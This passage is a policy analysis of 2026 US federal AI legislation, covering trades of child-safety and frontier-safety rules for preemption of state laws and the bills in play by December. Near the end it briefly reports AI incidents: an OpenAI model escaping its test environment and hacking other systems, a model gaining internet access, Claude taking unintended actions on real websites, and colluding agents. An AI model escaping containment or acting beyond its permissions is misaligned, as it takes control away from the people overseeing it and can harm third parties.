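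The White House also pressured other Republican states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) names Florida as one, and reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills that session. This pressure does more to explain why frontier rules failed in these states than competition from child safety does. It also gave child-safety groups a reason to keep their bills separate from frontier rules, the split Leicht had warned about.

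## March to December 2026: child safety offered in exchange for preemption

While the White House was pressing Republican states to drop their AI bills, it had no federal law to offer in their place. Two proposals for a federal law appeared in March 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of 18 March would have put heavy duties on AI companies and preempted little state law. The White House's framework of 20 March asked for broad preemption and few duties. In June the two sides tried to agree on a package that would trade child safety laws for preemption. Nobody reported that the package included the federal testing of advanced models that Blackburn had proposed. Congress had not passed such a package by early December.

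### Blackburn's draft of 18 March

Blackburn had helped defeat the ten-year ban in 2025 by abandoning her compromise with Ted Cruz, saying that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state laws. Her draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, was an attempt to write those protections. On the day she released it, she told a Senate hearing that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had also been working on it with the White House.

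The draft runs to nearly 300 pages because Blackburn built it largely out of existing bills by members of both parties. Four of them supply most of the protections for children and performers:

- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), her own bill, would make platforms take reasonable care in designing the features that keep users under 17 online, to prevent harms such as eating disorders, suicidal behavior and sexual exploitation.
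- The GUARD Act, from Josh Hawley, would ban AI companion chatbots for minors, make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and set fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves or draw them into sexual conversations.
- The NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn sponsors with the Democrat Chris Coons, would give people a property right in their voice and appearance. They could sue anyone who distributed an AI imitation without permission, and any platform that knowingly hosted one.
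- A bill from Lindsey Graham would repeal section 230 two years after enactment.

The draft would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to protect users of any age and let users and state attorneys general sue developers of defective AI systems.

Blackburn's draft would have left the states with most of their power, although she called it "one federal rulebook". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), found that each title of the draft has its own rule on state law. The KOSA and chatbot titles set minimum standards, so states could protect minors more strictly. The NO FAKES title would override state claims over digital imitations but spare some existing state laws, probably including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had worried about in 2025. A general savings clause would preserve laws that do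 not single out AI. Repealing section 230 would also end the preemption that has blocked many state claims against platforms since the *Zeran* decision of 1997. Barnes & Thornburg told clients not to assume that they could end their state compliance programs.

The main duty for frontier developers is in Title VI, which Blackburn took from another of Hawley's bills. It would create a program at the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or use as a weapon. Developers would have to take part and could not deploy a system until they had met the program's requirements, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, while the highest penalty in California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.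 Title VI is stricter than any of the three state frontier laws, none of which involves government testing. It is not a licensing system, however, because nothing in the summary requires a model to pass the evaluation.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticized this title of the draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Weights can represent billions of dollars of work and fit on a thumb drive, and the Energy Department has a poor record of keeping hackers out. It suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The foundation also objected that the draft allowed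 90 days and no new money to build the program. It preferred to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal center that already tests models by voluntary agreement.

The security objection is serious, but it concerns where the weights are kept, and evaluators can often test a model on its developer's own computers. The lack of money is a more basic problem. If the department could not staff the program, companies might have to wait for an office with almost no employees, or the evaluation might be reduced to a form that companies fill in.

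An earlier summary of the bill, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released without the text in December 2025, included more duties. Under this *Section-by-Section*, large frontier developers would have had to write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Their employees could have reported safety incidents anonymously. In return, the bill would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This was close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock recommends, although the summary gives no deadlines or penalties to compare with SB 53's.

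The March summary includes neither the duties nor the matching preemption. Two law firms that reviewed the March text, Barnes & Thornburg and Latham & Watkins, do not mention them either. Dropping both may have suited supporters of the state laws, because those laws would have stayed in force.

In April Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a coalition behind the draft. According to her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026), it included music and film industry groups, a mother whose 16-year-old son had died after online bullying, and three groups that work on AI policy and safety, among them Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation. One endorsement in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* praised the Energy Department's testing as an answer to the risks of superintelligence. So child-safety and frontier safety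 advocates supported the same bill, which Leicht had thought unlikely. But endorsing a discussion draft commits a group to little, and nobody had yet asked either group to give up the provisions it wanted.

### The White House framework of 20 March

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also begins with children. The administration asked Congress to require age checks, such as a parent confirming a child's age, on AI services that minors are likely to use. Those services would also need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and parents would get controls over privacy, screen time and content. But the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability", a common complaint about duties of care like KOSA's, because a court decides after the harm what care would have been reasonable.

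The White House asked for much broader preemption than Blackburn had offered. It wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws against fraud and child abuse, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. They could not regulate AI development at all, or penalize a developer when somebody else used its model to break the law. Blackburn wanted to repeal section 230, while the White House wanted a similar shield for AI companies. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* reported that Carson called the framework "230 on testosterone".

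The White House framework addresses frontier risk in one item, which recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most capable models and plan for potential concerns in consultation with developers. The framework puts no duty on developers, and in it the White House asks Congress not to create any new body to write AI rules. Transformer noted that the framework contains nothing like the reporting required by SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A ban on state regulation of AI development would probably have covered both laws, so the White House was asking Congress to remove these duties on frontier developers without replacing them.

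The two plans also conflicted on copyright. Blackburn's draft would declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, while the White House wanted to leave that question to the courts. In *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), Latham & Watkins expected the administration to resist the provision. House Republican leaders endorsed the White House framework on the day it came out, and four people told Transformer that Cruz would lead the effort to turn it into a bill. But Blackburn had defeated the ban a year earlier and had written the most complete draft, and by June the White House was negotiating with her.

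### What was on the table in June

Axios reported on 8 June that, according to Blackburn's spokesperson, the senator was finalizing the text of a preemption package with the White House that would contain the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements. The age verification requirements seem to be those of the App Store Accountability Act, which would move much of the work of checking ages from individual apps to Apple's and Google's app stores.

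That week White House officials briefed three conservative advocacy groups (the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project, and the Ethics and Public Policy Center) and the nonpartisan Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network. The officials included Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, and aides to the chief of staff and the first lady. The administration met separately with industry representatives, reportedly from Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Meta, Google and xAI build frontier models. Neither meeting's reported list of attendees includes an organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

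*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, based on unnamed people familiar with the meeting, that the officials presented five points about the package. One was about KOSA, two were about preempting state AI laws, and two were about app stores and app developers.

Accounts differ on what the package would preempt. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, Blackburn's office described the plan as subject-matter preemption, limited to the topics the package covered. Mitchell's sources described much broader preemption. They said the points included preempting state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act; all state social media protections for children, such as age verification and parental consent; and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official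 told Mitchell that the meeting was preliminary and produced no agreement, and that the administration had no position on the proposals discussed.

These are press accounts of a negotiation, written before the negotiators had published a draft. The statement from Blackburn's spokesperson is on the record. The five points come from people who attended a briefing or heard about it, some of whom were worried about preemption and may have described it in the worst light. The accounts agree on what Blackburn wanted, so that part is fairly reliable, but the scope of the preemption is uncertain.

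If Mitchell's sources were right, the deal would have been worse for state child safety laws than Blackburn's March draft, which included the GUARD Act and let states go further. In mid-June advocates were still lobbying to have the GUARD Act added to the package, while the officials were reportedly proposing to preempt the state versions. States would have lost their chatbot protections for minors without any federal chatbot law, much as Vermont lost its food labels years before the federal ones arrived.

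### The frontier duties that the deal left out

Nobody reported any duty on frontier developers in the June package:

| Provision | Blackburn, December 2025 | Blackburn, March 2026 | White House, March 2026 | Deal reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for catastrophic risk | Yes | Not listed | No | None reported |
| Published reports on frontier models | Yes | Not listed | No | None reported |
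| Reports to the government | To Homeland Security, and to the Energy Department on request | To the Energy Department on request | No | None reported |
| Federal evaluation before deployment | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk | Yes | Not listed | Probably, through the ban on regulating AI development | Unclear |

The White House was dealing with frontier testing separately. In the week before the Axios report, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that provided for voluntary testing of frontier models before release, and officials were due to meet AI companies to discuss how to measure the models' abilities. The administration could cite the voluntary program as action on frontier risk without needing Congress. This may have made Title VI look unnecessary to the administration's negotiators, although no report quotes anyone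 giving that reason.

Leicht had predicted that negotiators would cut frontier clauses that nobody powerful would defend. The reported terms fit his prediction, but they are weak evidence that child safety crowded those clauses out, because the section 230 repeal, the product liability rules, the copyright provisions and the reports on AI layoffs were also missing. Blackburn may have kept the bills she cared about most. Her office said the package would protect "kids, creators, and communities". Title VI had poor prospects anyway. As of late March, Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft, and most of the bills inside it had not been through a committee vote.

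The preemption clause would have determined how the omission of frontier rules affected California, New York and Illinois. Under the subject-matter preemption that Blackburn's office described, a package with no frontier rules would displace no state frontier laws. Under the broader preemption that the White House asked for in March, the same package would have left developers with no binding frontier duties. Frontier safety advocates therefore had little to gain from the June deal, and whether they had anything to lose depended on unpublished wording.

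### Why the talks stalled

The largest disagreement was over KOSA's duty of care. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved its own package, the KIDS Act, in March without bipartisan support. Its version of KOSA would require platforms to have policies against a shorter list of harms. The Senate's duty of care would cover product design, including endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms. Under the House approach, a company could write a policy against harassment without changing the feature that exposes children to it.

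Staff for Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, began serious talks in June. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that the committee then published a compromise, still without a duty of care. Blackburn objected, as she had to the 2025 version. She said the White House had signaled support for the duty of care, a shift from its March warning about open-ended liability.

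The House passed the compromise anyway, and on 16 July *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026) described it as a recently approved bipartisan package. The Senate's KOSA had no committee vote scheduled in June, according to *Policy Update June 2026* (Children and Screens, 2026). The chambers had already diverged on children's privacy in March, when the Senate passed its version of COPPA 2.0 while the House committee was working on a different one, which it then pulled.

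Blackburn also needed the child-safety groups, but many of them would not support her until they had read the preemption clause, and they did not yet have the text. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that his group would oppose any bill that preempted "far more than what you protect". He wanted the preemption to go no further than the federal protections, which is close to what Bullock asks for on frontier rules. Reports that Meta had dropped its opposition to the package alarmed another advocate, who had worked on KOSA and reasoned that a version Meta could accept was probably too weak. Meta had reason to like both the preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, which could shift some responsibility for children's safety to Apple and Google. The advocate's inference may be wrong, because a company may accept a strict federal rule to escape stricter or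 more varied state ones, as the toymakers did in 2008.

Supporters also considered adding the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography websites to verify users' ages. A poll commissioned by the American Principles Project found that 81 percent of Americans favored such checks, and one of Mitchell's sources thought including the act would make the package risky for Democrats to oppose. The House had already produced a weaker version, which applied only to sites where at least 30 percent of the content was pornographic and contained its own preemption language. Child-safety groups therefore preferred a separate Senate bill from Jim Banks.

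The White House was also divided over how much state law the deal should override, Axios reported, and Cochrane said some officials still wanted the broadest preemption possible. Broad preemption would have lost the support of child-safety groups and probably the Senate, but a narrow version would have given the technology industry little relief. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, supported a preemptive AI bill but warned that many senators were concerned about "not trampling state's rights". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, also wanted a law but saw little time in the calendar to pass one. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer would rather wait until after the November elections, when Democrats expected to be stronger.

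Free-speech objections led some people who wanted preemption to oppose the package. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, called preemption on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" and urged the administration to walk away. Opponents of KOSA have long argued that a platform facing lawsuits over harm to minors will remove lawful posts to be safe, much as the judges in *Zeran* expected services to delete whatever drew a complaint. Civil liberties campaigners also objected to age checks because adults would have to identify themselves too. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* urged readers to oppose the House and Senate bills and the App Store Accountability Act. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but a duty covering all of social media would restrict much more lawful speech. Courts could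 strike down that duty and leave the preemption in force, as they did with the 1996 Act.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself. Ash Johnson, a policy manager there, argued that tying it to bills still in dispute could "sabotage the ongoing debate" on each of them. Her alternative looks unpromising, since preemption without a popular protection had already failed twice in 2025. But she was right that the child safety bills brought their own opponents. KOSA had passed the Senate easily in 2024 but ran into difficulty in the House, whose leaders disliked its duty of care. Attaching preemption to the bill did nothing to change their minds and gave some of its most committed supporters a reason to hesitate.

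### The defense bill and the position in early December

Other child protection measures moved ahead without preemption. Over the summer Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, who lead the Senate Judiciary Committee, filed two of them as amendments to the annual defense bill. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible. The STOP CSAM Act, which Durbin wrote with Hawley, would let victims of child sexual abuse sue a platform that promoted the abuse or helped it happen, if the platform acted on purpose, knowingly or recklessly. Some platforms would also face penalties for not reporting child sexual abuse material.

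*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that by 17 November the Hawley and Durbin measure was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, a package of changes put forward by the bill's sponsors. Inclusion improves a measure's chances, but the two chambers still have to agree on a final text, and the leaders who negotiate it can drop anything they expect to cause trouble. The DEFIANCE Act had passed the Senate as a separate bill in January, but the House had not taken it up. Campaigners, including Paris Hilton, held a press conference on 17 November to demand a vote.

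The same day, Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate subcommittee that victims would have "a right in name only" if companies could move their suits into private arbitration. Children exploited through the gaming platform Roblox had found that its terms of use sent their claims to arbitration. Hawley and Durbin had just introduced a bill to ban such clauses in cases where a minor was harmed online, but it was not part of the defense package. The new right to sue could therefore become law before the measure that would let victims use it in court.

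The year after Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the defense bill, sponsors tried to use the bill to pass a child protection measure. Preemption would have lost the 2025 bill Democratic votes that it needed, while a measure against child exploitation loses few votes, if any. As with FOSTA in 2018, the sponsors sought a narrow new liability for conduct that no company wants to defend in public. Platforms would get no relief from state law in exchange.

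Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. Neither KOSA nor a deal between Blackburn and the White House had become law, and the KIDS Act had passed only the House. Bills that have not passed both chambers expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide which bills to revive and whether to include preemption.

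## June to December 2026: frontier safety bills with and without preemption

While Senator Blackburn and the White House discussed trading child safety laws for preemption, two House members proposed trading frontier safety rules for it. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026, would have put the first federal duties on frontier developers and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It had no child safety title. Over the next six months, new proposals would have given the federal government more power over dangerous models, but the three leading bills in early December would have left stricter state laws in force. Congress had not passed any of the three.

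### What the June draft offered

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the ten-year ban in 2025, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Bullock reports that she did so because of the announcement in April of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft covered many subjects besides frontier AI, including AI education, fraud and a requirement that employers give 60 days' notice when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

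The frontier rules are in Title I of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They would have turned CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, into a regulator with an authorized budget of $100 million a year. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell CAISI about serious incidents within 15 days. Much of this came from California's SB 53, but the bill would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the published documents, a power that SB 53 gives to nobody.

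The draft was strictest on audits. It would have required each large developer to undergo an audit every six months by an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, while Illinois will require one audit a year and no license for the auditor. To get a license, auditors would have had to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit their testing methods for approval. CAISI would have had to revoke the license of any auditor that approved inadequately protected models. Auditors would have seen unredacted records and reported to CAISI, which could have referred problems to the attorney general. An auditor who learned something that undermined an earlier finding would have had seven days to report it.

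Auditors would have judged whether the developer kept its own promises and whether its safeguards were good enough. The draft counts safeguards as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes on a literal reading. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while people with no connection to either would share the risk. In practice, the estimates of benefits and damage would both be guesses, and the developer would have an interest in a high estimate of the benefits.

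Each violation would have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have sued to enforce the federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft was stricter than the state laws in requiring developers to report some incidents even if nobody was harmed. But the draft did not count a model deceiving its developer as an incident, and it gave developers 15 days to report incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

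In return, states could not have kept or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. California would also have lost a law requiring developers to summarize their training data. Bullock thinks courts might also have applied the ban to some state laws on children and chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

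### Who objected

Obernolte and Trahan offered frontier safety protections in exchange for preemption, but these attracted much less support than child safety protections usually do. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that Democrats mainly disliked the preemption, while Republicans feared that the bill could inhibit innovation. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted opposition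 from some in the industry and said that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

Groups that work on frontier safety objected too, although the draft offered them more than any earlier preemption bill had. Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's state before the text came out. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it did not justify blocking the states. According to Roll Call, he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection.

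Leicht had expected frontier safety advocates to accept a deal like this while child safety groups pursued their own bills. Steinhauser instead cited the states' child safety laws in arguing against a frontier safety bill. His group had little to gain from a deal that made enemies of the child safety groups that had helped defeat the ten-year ban.

### Bullock's case for federal capacity

Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal rules on frontier AI yet proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He favored the rules because AI might have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, or even two, and the country might then need strict regulation. He argued that only the federal government could carry it out, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is responsible for national security under the Constitution. An agency needs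 years to learn how to regulate something this complicated, so he thought Congress should start building that capacity now, even if the first federal rules add little to what the states already require.

Eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration showed how it would act without such a law. On 12 June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Officials used powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established way to contest the decision. Bullock does not say whether the order was justified, but he argues that the government will keep improvising until Congress gives it a proper procedure.

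The weak point is the assumption that a statute would produce a competent regulator. The draft authorized money for CAISI, but Congress would still have had to provide it in a spending bill. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock replies that the legal structure would be useful even if officials neglected it at first, because a later scare might persuade them to use it. But CAISI's new legal basis would have expired after three years, perhaps before any scare happened.

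Two clauses in the text may also conflict, a problem Bullock does not discuss. One bars every government from regulating a company's activities using information the company shares with CAISI. The other tells CAISI to refer audit findings to the attorney general for enforcement. A developer could have argued that the first clause blocked the second, and Congress would have needed to fix this before relying on audits.

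Bullock found two other gaps. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It also left unclear whether a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records would have to change anything if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office signaled that it might correct both.

He judged the draft "net-negative" mainly because it would have blocked state laws. He is less concerned about the laws already in force than about those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks will probably be larger and harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so if the draft had become law, its 2026 rules might have stayed in place for years while models improved.

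The states' record supports this, since Illinois added outside audits only ten months after California passed its disclosure law. The draft's three-year limit only partly answers the objection, because Congress has twice made temporary limits on the states permanent. Bullock's judgement would be harder to defend if state lawmaking had stalled, or if the administration succeeded in stopping it as it did in Utah.

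### When state law would have ended and federal rules begun

The draft gave the federal government and the companies time to prepare:

| Time after enactment | What the draft required by then |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Commerce Department sets up CAISI as a separate agency |
| About 5 months | CAISI has a director |
| 180 days | CAISI opens a channel for incident reports |
| 1 year | Large developers publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors |
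| 3 years | CAISI's new legal basis and the transparency duties expire |

If the ban on state laws had begun on the day of signing, as the ban on Vermont's food labels did in 2016, California's requirement that developers publish frameworks would have ended as much as a year before a federal one replaced it. Developers would probably have kept their frameworks online, but nobody could have fined them for violating those frameworks. Federal law would have required frameworks for only two of the three years in which states could not require them.

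Even that schedule was optimistic. A new director would have had about a month to open the incident reporting channel. Developers could hire only licensed auditors, and CAISI could not license anyone until it had written the rules. The licensing section set no deadline for those rules. If CAISI had taken as long as the Department of Agriculture took to write its food labeling rules, most of the three years would have passed without audits, because Illinois could not have enforced its own audit law in the meantime.

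The federal schedule is not worse on every point. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028. If the president had signed the draft in January 2027, federal audits would also have been due in January 2028, and twice as often. Congress could have avoided the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began, much as the 2016 chemical safety law does for existing state rules.

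### July to October: more federal power, with preemption still attached

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the four other sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that separated the frontier rules from the workforce and research titles. They seem to have listened to the complaints about preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly kept state laws protecting minors. This was close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock wanted, though it would still have prevented states from adopting stricter frontier rules.

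The bill also gave the Commerce Secretary power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could have demanded a hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to federal court. Breaking an order would have cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could have restricted a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would have made it harder to repeat the Fable 5 order on those grounds.

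The July version weakened the audits for some companies, however. The June version had required an auditor to judge whether every large developer's safeguards were adequate. In July, this applied only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers in the tier below needed only a yearly compliance check. The summary also lists no protection for whistleblowers, though Bullock had asked for a stronger one. The bill did set a 180-day deadline for the rules on frameworks and auditors, which would have shortened the gap between state and federal law if officials had met it.

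The sponsors presented uniformity as a benefit. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, said the bill would provide clear standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, another Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that could pass and get signed. The House did not vote on it that summer. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none had reached the House floor.

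Reuters reported in September that John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a separate Senate bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the report, which cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would have let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in court. It would also have overridden state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published a text, so people outside the talks could not tell how many.

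Cruz, who had led the Senate's attempt at a ten-year ban, was now negotiating a federal power to stop a model's release. But he still wanted preemption, and the negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

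In October the libertarian Cato Institute responded to Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier framework with *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), which argued that a federal framework could help consumers and companies only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. A week later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws, let evaluators work without a license, and allowed the government to block a model only after proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

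That episode suggests how far expectations had moved. In spring 2025, preemption had come with no federal duties. By October 2026, an AI company was proposing federal duties and a limited power to block models, and critics attacked the proposal as too weak.

### The three bills of December

By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier bills, compared by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift". The table sets them beside the earlier proposals:

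| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Can the government block a model? | Stricter state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed auditors | No | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors; licensed ones for the largest developers | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | New ones blocked |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Disputed | Yes | Blocked, to an unpublished extent |
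| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Evaluators without licenses | Only by persuading a court | Some blocked |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Yes | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes, and release needs approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Kept |

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though the two are still talking. The new version is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalize what the Trump administration was already doing case by case. The SI Force, a White House body, had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety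 auditors, a duty that Illinois had needed a statute to create.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of these bills. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

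Most of these measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would do less harm than a similar one in the June draft, because the California, New York and Illinois laws would apply in the meantime. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House had stopped Utah's own frontier bill in February, which may help explain why Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted that room.

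### What changed the terms

The federal duties became stricter before the preemption disappeared, and different events seem to explain the two changes.

The announcement of Mythos did the most to bring federal duties into the debate. Bullock traces the administration's new concern about frontier models, including its June order on voluntary testing, to that announcement. Alarm about the model also persuaded Trahan, a Democrat, to accept the June draft's preemption of state development laws in exchange for federal rules. A state official worried about the same model might have opposed preemption instead.

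Safety incidents then made it easier to argue for emergency powers. In the week of 20 July, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into other systems. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited the escape when she and the other sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. On the same day, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The escape probably did not lead to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because the printed text is dated 22 July and the sponsors must have negotiated it earlier (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

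More incidents followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in its most advanced training from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government ones. Schiff had already cited developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and Jacobs and Beyer both pointed to recent incidents when they published their outline. These events are good evidence for why the duties grew, but they do not explain why preemption disappeared, since the Senate negotiators and Anthropic both kept it in their drafts that autumn.

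The election is the best explanation for that. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins, and all three bills that leave state law alone date from December. Preemption had been Obernolte's condition for federal rules, and House Democrats had objected to it from the start. Once Democrats knew they would control the House from January, Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a hearing for her bill, and she rewrote it without Obernolte and without preemption. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI decided few races, but that industry-backed campaign groups did badly and those favoring safety rules did well. That gave members less reason to fear the industry's money, which Leicht had expected to defeat frontier clauses.

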